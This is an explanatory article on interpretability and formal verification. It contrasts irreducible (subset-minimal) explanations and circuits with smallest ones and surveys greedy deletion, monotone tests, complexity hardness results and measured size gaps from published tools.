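# Irreducible versus smallest: explanations, circuits and counterexamples in AI safety work

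## What makes an answer irreducible, and what makes it the smallest

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms a person can check, and formal verification tries to prove that a network obeys a given rule. Tools from both fields often return a short list of the input features that decided a prediction or the internal components that produce a behaviour. Suppose an overseer, who must decide whether to release a model, receives a list of five entries with a guarantee that the explanation fails if any entry is removed. A different list with a single entry may explain the behaviour just as well, and the tool may have had no practical way of finding it. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the five entries are the whole reason for the behaviour, or the shortest way to state it, though the overseer will naturally read it that way.

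Computer scientists call an answer *minimal* when no part of it can be removed without making it fail, and *minimum* when no smaller answer exists. Few people outside the field distinguish the two terms. Every minimum answer is minimal, but a minimal answer can be far larger than the minimum.

### Three kinds of answer

The simplest kind of answer explains a single prediction. Suppose a model f is given an input x, such as a loan application with thirty fields. A *sufficient set* S is a group of input features that, held at their current values, fix the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write this condition as f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z, where the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from z. All thirty fields together are always sufficient, but an applicant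 learns nothing from an explanation that lists the entire form, so the size of the set matters.

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers say produces a given behaviour. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components (neurons, attention heads or convolution filters, depending on the level of detail they choose) and whose edges are the connections between them, so a circuit is a subgraph. To check the circuit, they run the model with the outputs of all components outside it replaced by zeros, averages or values from another input. A *faithfulness test* is the yes-or-no condition that the circuit must then meet to count as reproducing the full model.

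A much-discussed example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyzes how the language model GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to supply the name that completes a sentence about two people. If Mary and John went to the store and "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The full model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and a circuit of 26 heads accounts for most of this performance. How small that circuit seems depends a good deal on the unit. It contains 18% of the model's 144 heads, or 1.1% if each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence, as Wang and colleagues do.

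A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and either proves that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output or finds one that does, called a counterexample. A counterexample can be treated as a set by listing the features that differ between it and a reference input that the model handles correctly. This list is a *contrastive set*, a set of features whose change, with all others fixed, can alter the prediction. If the list is short, changing a few features is enough to break the model. A verifier normally stops at the first violation it finds, which is not necessarily the smallest.

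Methods for finding the other two kinds of answer also rely heavily on verifiers. To test whether some features of x are sufficient, one can have a verifier search all the inputs that agree with x on those features, treating any prediction that differs from the one for x as unsafe. The features are sufficient if none of those inputs gets an unsafe prediction.

### Greedy deletion

The usual way to shrink an answer is to remove its elements one at a time, which requires a list of the elements and a test.

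1. Start with everything: all the features, or the whole network. This passes trivially.
2. Leave out the first element on the list and run the test on what remains.
3. If the test still passes, the element stays out for good. If it fails, put the element back.
4. Move on to the next element, until each has had one turn.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses this procedure to explain the predictions of small neural networks, with a constraint solver as the test. It takes one solver call per feature. The result is always sufficient, because the procedure keeps only sets that pass the test.

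A toy model with n yes-or-no features shows what can go wrong:

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND ... AND xn)

When every feature equals 1, f = 1. The procedure goes through the features in numerical order, so it leaves out x1 first. Features x2 to xn are still fixed at 1, so the bracket is true and f stays at 1 whatever the value of x1. The test passes, and x1 stays out. The procedure then leaves out x2 as well. Setting both x1 and x2 to 0 makes f = 0, so the test fails and x2 goes back in. The same happens with every later feature, because x1 can now be 0, and then a single 0 inside the bracket makes f = 0. The procedure ends with the n−1 features x2 to xn, none of which can be removed.

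But x1 alone is sufficient. The *size gap*, the ratio of the size of the answer found to the size of the smallest answer, is n−1 for a model with n features, so it is 9 for a model with ten. The gap grows without limit as features are added, while the guarantee that every listed feature is needed still holds.

This happened because x1 came first. If any other feature comes first, the procedure drops it, and the bracket can no longer hold by itself. The test then fails when x1's turn comes, so the procedure keeps x1 and drops the rest. Shuffling the list usually fixes this example, since only one in n orders starts with x1, but it does not work in general. Suppose there are 101 features, and f equals 1 when x1 is 1 or when at least ten of the other hundred are. At the all-ones input, x1 alone suffices, but so do any ten of the others. The procedure discards x1 if ten or more of the others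 remain at its turn, which happens in 91 of x1's 101 possible positions. About nine shuffles in ten therefore return ten features instead of one.

Ignatiev and colleagues found that the order in which they deleted pixels changed the explanation they got for real images. They trained small networks to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images. When they deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the remaining explanation was in the bottom part of the image. It was logically correct but did little to help a person understand why the network classified the image as a 3. Deleting the pixels far from the centre first gave a second explanation, and deleting the dark pixels first gave a third. All three were irreducible. They suggest trying several orders to find an explanation that people can interpret more easily. This is reasonable advice on presentation,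 but it also means that the explanation an overseer sees depends partly on the order someone chose.

### Four grades of minimality

"Nothing can come out" had one clear meaning in the earlier examples, but it has several for circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) separates them using a network with six components and two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Component v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, and v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2. Component v6 outputs x2 XOR x2, which is always 0 because XOR gives 1 only when its two inputs differ.

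The network XORs all six outputs together. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 XOR x2, and v6 adds nothing, so the result is x2. A circuit here is any subset of the six components, and it passes the faithfulness test if the XOR of its components' outputs equals x2 on all four possible inputs.

A *quasi-minimal* circuit passes the test and contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced the notion in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* and call such a component a breaking point. Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example, which fails without v1 because the other four cancel to 0. Removing any other one of the five also makes it fail, although the definition requires only one such component. The full network of six is a clearer example, because removing v1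 makes it fail but removing v6 does not.

A *locally minimal* circuit passes but would fail if any single component were removed. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is an example. Removing v1 makes the other two cancel to 0, and removing either v2 or v3 changes the output to x1 XOR x2. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which still computes x2, so checking components one at a time cannot reveal the smaller circuit.

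A *subset-minimal* circuit passes and has no smaller passing circuit inside it. For example, {v2, v4} computes x1 XOR x1 XOR x2, which is x2, while v2 alone gives x1 and v4 alone gives x1 XOR x2. Hadad and colleagues describe it as a circuit that fails after the removal of any subset of its components. "Subset" has to mean a nonempty subset here, because a passing circuit still passes when nothing is removed, so otherwise no circuit would qualify. From here on, "irreducible" means subset-minimal unless a weaker grade is named.

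A *minimum* circuit, which Hadad and colleagues call cardinally minimal, is a passing circuit of the smallest possible size. In this network it is {v1}.

The network is small enough to count every case. Of the 64 possible selections of components, 16 pass the test.

| Grade | Condition on a passing circuit | Example | How many of the 16 qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some single removal breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | 16 |
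| Locally minimal | Every single removal breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any nonempty part breaks it | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Minimum | No smaller circuit passes | {v1} | 1 |

Quasi-minimality, the lowest grade, excludes nothing in this case, but a quasi-minimal circuit can be found with few tests. A binary search puts the components in order, removes the first half and runs the test. It then removes more components if the circuit passes and fewer if it fails, halving the range in doubt until it finds the single component whose removal makes the circuit fail. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components. A single greedy pass needs one test per component. It always passes through a quasi-minimal circuit, but it may not end at a locally minimal one, because a component that was needed early in the pass can become removable after others are gone.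 Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees local minimality, but in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, those three procedures would take about 8 tests, 144 tests, and up to 10,440 tests. The difference matters when each test is a long run of a verifier. The obvious way to find the minimum is to try all 2^144 subsets of heads. For neural networks in general, finding the minimum is usually computationally infeasible.

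### Monotone tests

Greedy deletion did better on the OR model than it can do on the XOR network. On the OR model, a single pass gave an answer that was too long but irreducible. The difference is whether the test is *monotone*, meaning that if a set passes, every set containing it also passes. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) gives the same condition in reverse, that if a set fails, all its subsets fail. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, reduce many problems in logic to finding a minimal set under a monotone test. They point out that "has at least K elements" is monotone, while "has an odd number of elements" is not, since each added element changes the result.

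With a monotone test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal answer. Suppose instead that it ends with a set C and that some proper subset D of C also passes the test. Let e be an element of C that is not in D. When the procedure tried removing e, the remaining set still contained all of D, so by monotonicity it passed the test and the procedure dropped e. This contradicts e being in C.

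The test for a sufficient set of features is monotone, because fixing more features leaves fewer ways for the others to vary. The pass over the OR model therefore had to end at an irreducible set, but that set could still be much larger than the smallest one. Monotonicity only rules out a smaller answer inside the set found, and the smaller answer, x1, was outside it.

Contrastive sets are monotone too, provided the features in the set may take any values. A contrastive set stays contrastive when one more feature is allowed to change, since that feature can keep its original value. Monotonicity is no longer guaranteed if we keep the particular values from a verifier's counterexample and restore the features one at a time, because two of the changes may have been cancelling each other out.

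Cancellation also defeats greedy deletion on the XOR network, where {v1} passes, {v1, v2} fails, and {v1, v2, v3} passes again. Starting from all six components, greedy deletion removes v6 and then stops at {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, because removing any one of those five breaks the circuit. Changing the order of deletion or running a second pass doesn't help. An overseer would receive five components, each certified as indispensable, even though v1 alone is enough and the other four are two pairs that cancel.

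Ordinary addition has the same weakness as XOR. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, by Niels and Iván, criticises the minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. A component meets the criterion if there is some group of other components whose removal would make the further removal of that component change performance a lot. Niels and Iván's toy network adds the outputs of three components, where A does the task alone, another always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The circuit with all three counts as minimal, although A by itself performs identically. If the two constants are treated as one component, the circuit no longer counts as minimal, because removing the merged component does no harm. So whether a circuit is minimal in this sense depends partly on how finely the researcher divided up the network. Hadad and colleagues build a similar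 example from ReLU units, a standard part of neural networks, and show that any number of cancelling pairs can be added. However many there are, greedy deletion returns the entire network if the components are taken in a suitable order.

Trained networks contain parts that counteract each other. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, which they named Negative Name Mover Heads, that push the output away from the correct name. Adding such a head to a circuit that already matched the full model could plausibly spoil the match until a part that offsets it was added too, which would be a milder form of the pattern in the XOR network.

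Loosening the test can destroy monotonicity even for input features. Many researchers find strict sufficiency too demanding and require only that the prediction hold with at least a chosen probability when the remaining features vary at random. For example, a model might refuse loans only to applicants who have debts and no guarantor, where half of all applicants have debts and, independently, half have a guarantor. For an approved applicant with both, and a threshold of 70%, the test passes with no features fixed, because the model approves 75% of all applicants. It fails when only the debts are fixed, because the approval rate drops to 50%, and passes again at 100% when both features are fixed. Bassan and colleagues point out that greedy deletion under such a test does not always end at a subset-minimal set.

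Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity for circuits by making the test stricter. The circuit must match the full model, within a tolerance, on every input in a region. It must do so for all the values that components outside the circuit could produce over a region at least as large, rather than for one fixed value such as zero. Adding a component to the circuit then restricts that component to its true value, which was already among the values tested. The smaller circuit's test therefore covers every case in the larger circuit's test, by the same argument that applies to input features. The argument requires that the network be able to produce every combination of component values taken from different inputs. This is a strong requirement for a trained network, because its components all respond to the same input and so tend to vary together.

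Circuit discovery as most researchers practise it does not guarantee a minimal circuit. The automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those with a small enough effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding minimal circuits is computationally hard, and argue that a procedure this fast is therefore unlikely to do it. They think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many components that could each be removed without breaking the circuit.

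## Why the smallest answer is usually out of reach

Greedy deletion needs 784 tests to explain a prediction about a 784-pixel image. Suppose it returns six pixels, and an overseer wants to know whether five would have been enough. The obvious way to find out is to test every set of five pixels, of which there are about 2.4 trillion. A cleverer method might avoid most of those tests on a particular network, but almost certainly no method can do so on every network, even if the overseer would accept an explanation many times larger than the smallest.

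### Guessing and checking

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can this logical formula be true?" is in NP, because an assignment of values that makes the formula true proves that the answer is yes. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof. "Is this formula true under every assignment?" is in coNP, because a single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no.

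A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP itself. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the theorems below include the condition "unless P = NP".

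For a neural network, checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is a coNP problem. One input that agrees with x on those features and gets a different prediction proves that the set is not sufficient. Asking whether any small sufficient set exists puts a guess in front of that check:

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for every input z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).

Problems of this form, a guess followed by a for-all check, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. They are probably harder than NP problems, because even someone who guesses the right set has no quick way to prove it is right.

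*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard both problems are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. The simplest is the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The results in the third column of the table follow from greedy deletion.

| Model | Check one given set | Find a subset-minimal set | Decide whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists |
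|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Multilayer network | coNP-complete | One coNP-complete check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In a perceptron, each feature moves the total towards or away from the current prediction by an amount that depends only on its own weight. The best k features to hold fixed are therefore the k that move the total furthest towards that prediction, so only that set needs checking.

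With a decision tree, it is easy to check whether holding a set of input values fixed guarantees the prediction. One looks for a leaf that has the opposite prediction and that an input with those values could still reach, which takes a single pass over the tree. There is no similar shortcut for finding the smallest such set. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method for finding it would also solve a graph problem already known to be NP-complete.

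Multilayer networks have both difficulties. Their units can imitate any logical circuit, so questions about formulas can be rewritten as questions about networks. The hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

A single greedy pass can find a subset-minimal set without guessing, because sufficiency is monotone. Each step may require a slow verifier run, but the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of features.

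### Settling for an approximation

An overseer might not need the exact minimum. A method that always returned a set at most twice as large as the smallest (a factor-2 approximation) would be very useful. But for explanations, even much weaker guarantees are infeasible.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies which features a model needs across all inputs rather than for one prediction. A set passes if any two inputs that agree on it get the same output. Simas starts from a logical formula φ with n variables and builds a model with 2n+1 yes-or-no features, namely a gate g and two strings x and y of n features each:

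F(g, x, y) = g AND (φ(x) OR x = y)

If φ is true under every assignment, the bracket is always true, so F equals g, and g alone is enough. If some assignment a makes φ false, then at the input g = 1, x = a, y = a, the output is 1 only because the two strings match. Turning g off or changing any single feature of y changes the output to 0. Every feature of x matters too, because when g = 1, x = a and y differs from a in one place, F is 0, and changing x in that same place makes the strings match and F becomes 1. The smallest passing set therefore contains either one feature or all 2n+1.

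A method that always came within a factor smaller than 2n+1 of the smallest answer would tell these two cases apart, and so decide whether φ is always true. No polynomial-time method can do that unless P = NP. Returning every feature already achieves the factor 2n+1 without any search.

All the difficulty in this construction comes from the check. Simas also proves that when every combination of feature values is allowed, there is only one irreducible set, and it is the smallest. Greedy deletion with a perfect verifier would find it.

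A similar trick works for strict sufficiency at a single prediction. Let the model be g AND φ, where g is a single feature and each variable of φ is the XOR of its own group of m other features, and take an input with output 1. If φ is always true, g alone is sufficient. Otherwise, a sufficient set must contain g and all m features of at least one group, because if every group had a free feature, the variables of φ could take any values, including ones that make φ false. The smallest sufficient set therefore has size 1 if φ is always true and at least m+1 if it isn't, and m can be large.

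Both constructions depend on rare exceptions, since a single falsifying assignment among billions is enough to change the answer. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, allow such exceptions by using the looser test from the previous section, under which the prediction need only hold with probability at least δ. Computing this probability exactly is hard, but sampling gives a good estimate. Their bound shows that 220 random inputs are enough to distinguish sets that keep the prediction at least 90% of the time from those that keep it less than 80% of the time, correctly at least two times in three. Repeating the procedure makes errors as rare as we like.

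The check is now cheap, but finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for a model with d features and any α above 0, no polynomial-time method comes within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest set unless P = NP. This holds for any threshold δ below 1, with or without the slack. To give a sense of scale, for d = 784 and α = 0.1 the factor is about 400, while returning the whole image is within a factor of 784. (The theorem concerns growth as d increases, so it does not establish a limit for images of exactly this size.)

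Their proof uses a model shaped like the OR example, with two separate ways to produce the output 1:

- A formula φ is true, where each of its variables is the AND of several copies of a feature.
- A long list of extra features all equal 1.

At the all-ones input the second condition holds, so the output is 1. If some assignment makes φ true, a small set of features is enough. It fixes every copy of the variables that should be 1 and lets the other copies vary. Each remaining variable is the AND of several random values, so it is nearly always 0, as it should be. If no assignment makes φ true, the first condition never holds, and the set has to contain almost the entire long list. The list can be so long that even a very poor approximation of the smallest set would reveal whether φ can be true.

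### Hitting sets and the Unique Games Conjecture

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, which makes it a *hitting set* for them. If it missed a contrastive set, changing the features in that contrastive set could change the prediction without changing any feature in the first set. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some input agrees with x on that set but gets a different prediction. The features on which that input differs from x form a contrastive set that the first set misses.

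Suppose a model is an AND of two-feature ORs, such as (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x3 OR x4), and the input is all ones. Each pair is a contrastive set, because setting both of its features to 0 makes the output 0. If we draw the features as points and the pairs as lines between them, the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set of points that touches every line. This is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-complete. Checking whether a given set is sufficient takes only one run of the model here, with all the other features set to 0.

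A simple method finds a hitting set at most twice the size of the smallest one. It picks a pair that the set does not yet hit, adds both of its features, and repeats until the set hits every pair. The chosen pairs never overlap, so any hitting set needs at least one feature from each. The OR model from the previous section is also a case of vertex cover, because it can be rewritten as (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND ... AND (x1 OR xn). The method picks one pair, such as x1 and x2, and stops. Its answer contains a removable feature, but for large n it is far smaller than the irreducible answer of n−1 features.

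If the contrastive sets have k features each, the same method gets within a factor of k of the smallest answer. Dinur, Guruswami and colleagues (2003) proved in *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover* that for k of at least 3, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor below k−1. Khot and Regev showed in *Vertex Cover Might be Hard to Approximate to within 2 − ε* that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor below k, including for ordinary vertex cover, where k is 2.

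A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable determines the value the other must have. According to the unique games conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about formulas, to unique games.

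With that proof, Khot and Regev's result depends only on P and NP being different. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method approximates vertex cover within a constant below 2, or the smallest hitting set for k-element sets within a constant below k. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a direct proof for vertex cover that does not use unique games.

Raising the limit from k−1 to k makes little practical difference. If every contrastive set has ten features, the best conceivable guarantee moves from nine times the minimum to ten. But the higher limit means that a very simple method already has the best possible constant guarantee for sets of fixed size. More importantly for overseers, these limits apply even when checking a set takes almost no computation, so faster verifiers would not remove them.

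Sets of varying sizes allow a different guarantee if they can all be listed. Simas applies a standard method to explicit tables of inputs. The method repeatedly keeps the feature that separates the most remaining conflicts, which are pairs of inputs that need different outputs. With M distinct constraints, the resulting set of features is at most 1 + ln M times the size of the smallest possible set, or about eight times for a thousand constraints. A neural network does not come with such a table, and one that covered every input would usually be far too long to write.

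### When even an irreducible answer is hard to find

Relaxing the test can make the problem worse. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues apply the probabilistic test to decision trees, where the probability is easy to compute exactly. Greedy deletion can then stop too early, as in the loan example from the previous section. On one of their trees, which has three features, it cannot remove any feature at a threshold of 5/8, even though the empty set passes the test.

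Arenas and colleagues prove that no other polynomial-time method can reliably do better unless P = NP. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether some smaller part of a given set does at least as well, and use this to prove that finding a subset-minimal set is hard when the user may choose the threshold. Finding a minimum set is hard for every fixed threshold. Under strict sufficiency, however, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set for any decision tree in polynomial time. So a researcher who relaxes the test to get shorter and more realistic explanations may lose the guarantee of irreducibility, even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

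### Circuits

Adolfi and colleagues similarly analyze circuits in multilayer networks. The difficulty depends on what the circuit has to do and how many inputs the faithfulness test covers.

| What the researcher looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of limited size that does so on every yes-or-no input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
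| A smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output (ablation) | NP-hard |
| A smallest set of neurons that changes the output when held at a chosen value (clamping) | NP-hard |
| A smallest set of neurons whose activity, copied from another input, carries over its output (patching) | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Polynomial |

The first two rows match the earlier results for features. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, so the only hard part is finding the right circuit. If the circuit must work on every input, checking it again means showing that no input makes it fail. The only circuit in the table that is easy to find is the quasi-minimal one, which may contain many removable parts.

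For the first row, Adolfi and colleagues encode a graph problem called *clique*, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other. Their network has one neuron for each point and one for each line connecting two points. A line's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present. For k = 4, the output neuron fires if at least six line neurons fire, because four fully connected points have six lines between them.

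Suppose the graph contains four points that are all joined to each other and, elsewhere, six lines that share no endpoints. A circuit built on the four points needs 4 point neurons, 6 line neurons, the input and the output, which makes 12. A circuit built on the separate lines needs 12 point neurons instead of 4, for a total of 20. Both are irreducible, because removing any neuron leaves fewer than six working lines or cuts off the input or output. Adding neurons to a working circuit never breaks it in this network, so a single greedy pass always ends at an irreducible circuit. But finding out whether a 12-neuron circuit exists means solving the clique problem.

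Looking only for very small circuits probably does not keep the search manageable. Trying every group of k points in a graph of n points takes roughly n^k steps, so the exponent grows with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that no method can avoid such growth unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are the same, and most researchers believe they are different. This holds even for four-layer networks whose connection weights are all 0 or 1. Their second proof, which starts from the vertex cover problem, also rules out one kind of approximation.

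### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every model, but the hard models in the proofs are artificial ones that encode a formula or a graph. People don't train networks to do that, so the networks they use could be much easier cases. Wäldchen and colleagues make this point about their own result, noting that people regularly solve optimization problems that are NP-hard in general. They still think that anything better than a heuristic will require restrictions on the problem. Barceló and colleagues also list the worst-case focus as a limitation of their work.

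Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Arenas and colleagues translated their decision-tree problems into logical formulas and found that SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment that makes a formula true, could handle practical instances. But decision trees are a favourable case, because checking a set is easy for them. Duplicated machinery in a trained network could make small circuits easier to find, because there would be more of them, but a researcher would then have several competing explanations.

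NP-hardness doesn't rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial time but faster than trying every possibility. Until recently, many theorists assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis limited how fast such algorithms could be. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a Lean formalization. The results in this section assume only that P and NP differ or, for small circuits, that FPT and W[1] differ. The hypothesis was one of the main reasons to believe that FPT and W[1] differ, so that assumption now has less support, but it has not been refuted.

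The refutation makes no difference to any computation someone could run today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

Even if small answers are easy to find in trained networks, proving that they are the smallest is a separate task. If a heuristic finds a sufficient set of five pixels in the 784-pixel image, then the minimum is at most five. Proving that it is exactly five means ruling out all 15.6 billion sets of four. A solver can sometimes rule out many of them at once, but we can't infer from these theorems how often that would happen on a trained network.

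## The view that an irreducible answer is close enough

Many researchers who build explanation tools settle for an irreducible answer, knowing that it may not be the smallest. They argue that it takes little compute to find, is usually only a little larger than the minimum, and has a guarantee that popular alternatives lack.

One popular alternative is Anchors, which samples variations of an input to pick out the part that seems to decide the prediction. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, took Anchors explanations for 100 images of handwritten digits and overlaid each on 1,000 other images. Only 37 of the 100 explanations kept the prediction unchanged every time. The paper's own tool, also called VeriX, uses greedy deletion with a verifier, so its explanations come with a proof. They averaged 181 pixels, against 495 for Anchors. But the proof covers only changes that move each of the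 other pixels by at most 5% of its range, so the two tools were meeting different standards.

### Nine small datasets

The claim about size goes back to measurements Ignatiev and colleagues made in 2018. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features. For every entry in each dataset, they tried to find both an irreducible explanation, using greedy deletion, and a smallest one.

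To find a minimum sufficient set, they used the fact that any sufficient set has to hit every contrastive set. Their program computes a smallest set of features that hits every contrastive set found so far, and a solver checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver's counterexample supplies another contrastive set, and the program tries again. The first set that passes is a minimum, because any smaller set would miss at least one of the contrastive sets already found.

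The program finished on nine datasets. The table gives average sizes in features and average times for the faster of their two solvers.

| Dataset (features) | Irreducible | Minimum | Irreducible larger by | Seconds, irreducible | Seconds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 2% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 8.92 | 3% | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 4.86 | 6% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
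| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 9% | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 6.44 | 14% | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 15% | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 4.51 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 22% | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 32% | 0.13 | 0.25 |

On eight of the nine datasets, the irreducible explanations were longer than the minimum ones by about one feature or less, and on hepatitis by two. Finding the minimum ones took 2 to 48 times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that irreducible explanations are "usually just a bit larger" and that the overall advantage of minimum ones "seems questionable". *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) makes a similar claim for the looser, probabilistic test, under which greedy deletion may not reach an irreducible set.

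For some datasets, the average excess in features supports the view better than the percentages do. An irreducible explanation that isn't a minimum one has at least one feature too many. The average excess on glass is 0.14 features, so at least 85% of the irreducible explanations there must have been minimum. The same reasoning gives at least two-thirds for breast-cancer and cleveland.

However, the gap on glass could not have been large. The minimum explanation averaged 7.68 of the 9 features, so even an explanation listing all nine would have been only 17% too long. The largest gap was on voting, which predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 votes. Its minimum was also the smallest share of the features (22%). The pattern is not perfect, since spect has a small minimum but only a moderate gap. Still, we should be careful about applying these percentages to a model with thousands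 of features, where an irreducible explanation could be far longer than a short minimum.

Averages also hide individual cases. On the hepatitis dataset, the shortest minimum explanation for any entry had four features and the shortest irreducible explanation had six, so for at least one entry the irreducible explanation was at least 50% longer than the minimum one. Someone who wants to know why a model made one particular prediction can't tell from the average whether their explanation is also much longer than it needs to be.

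### Where the gap is unmeasured

On the other three datasets (australian, auto and backache), the program did not find a minimum explanation for every entry within the 30-minute limit per dataset. The number of features alone doesn't account for this, since australian has only 14.

Because of these failures, the overall averages cover different sets of data. Ignatiev and colleagues report that irreducible explanations contain 60.5% of the features on average across all 12 datasets, and minimum ones 52.6% across only nine. On those nine, the irreducible average is 58.2%, so the difference shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to 5.6, which favors the view that an irreducible answer is close enough. But on the other three datasets, irreducible explanations contained 68% of the features on average, and nobody knows how much of that was unnecessary.

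The handwritten digits were a harder test, although the networks again had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons. Finding an irreducible explanation took 53 seconds on average, and the explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The program found no minimum explanations within an hour. The evidence that the gap is small therefore comes only from problems small enough for the program to find the minimum. A 500-pixel explanation could be close to the smallest possible size or many times larger.

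### Choosing a better order

The order of deletion determines which irreducible answer a tool finds, so tool builders try to delete the least important features first. VeriX sets each pixel to zero or inverts it, one pixel at a time, and records how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls. It then tries to delete the pixels in order from least to most sensitive.

On the handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. The comparison also tells us something about the size gap, even though nobody computed a minimum. The minimum can't be larger than any sufficient set that someone has found, so it averaged at most 181 pixels, and the random-order explanations were at least 63% larger than necessary. (VeriX keeps a pixel if a check runs past its time limit of 300 seconds, so some of these explanations may not be strictly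 irreducible.)

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's score for the predicted class when only that pixel varies. It tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, because varying them can lower the score least. It also tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the test fails, which saves time without changing the answer. The table compares the original VeriX with this combination of ordering and batching on three convolutional networks for images and two transformers, one that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

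| Task | VeriX size | VeriX seconds | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ seconds | VeriX larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 | 5% |
| Traffic signs | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 | 60% |
| Everyday objects | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 | 20% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 150.2 | 749 | 91.2 | 378 | 65% |
| Film reviews (words or parts of words) | 20.0 | 161 | 15.0 | 37 | 33% |

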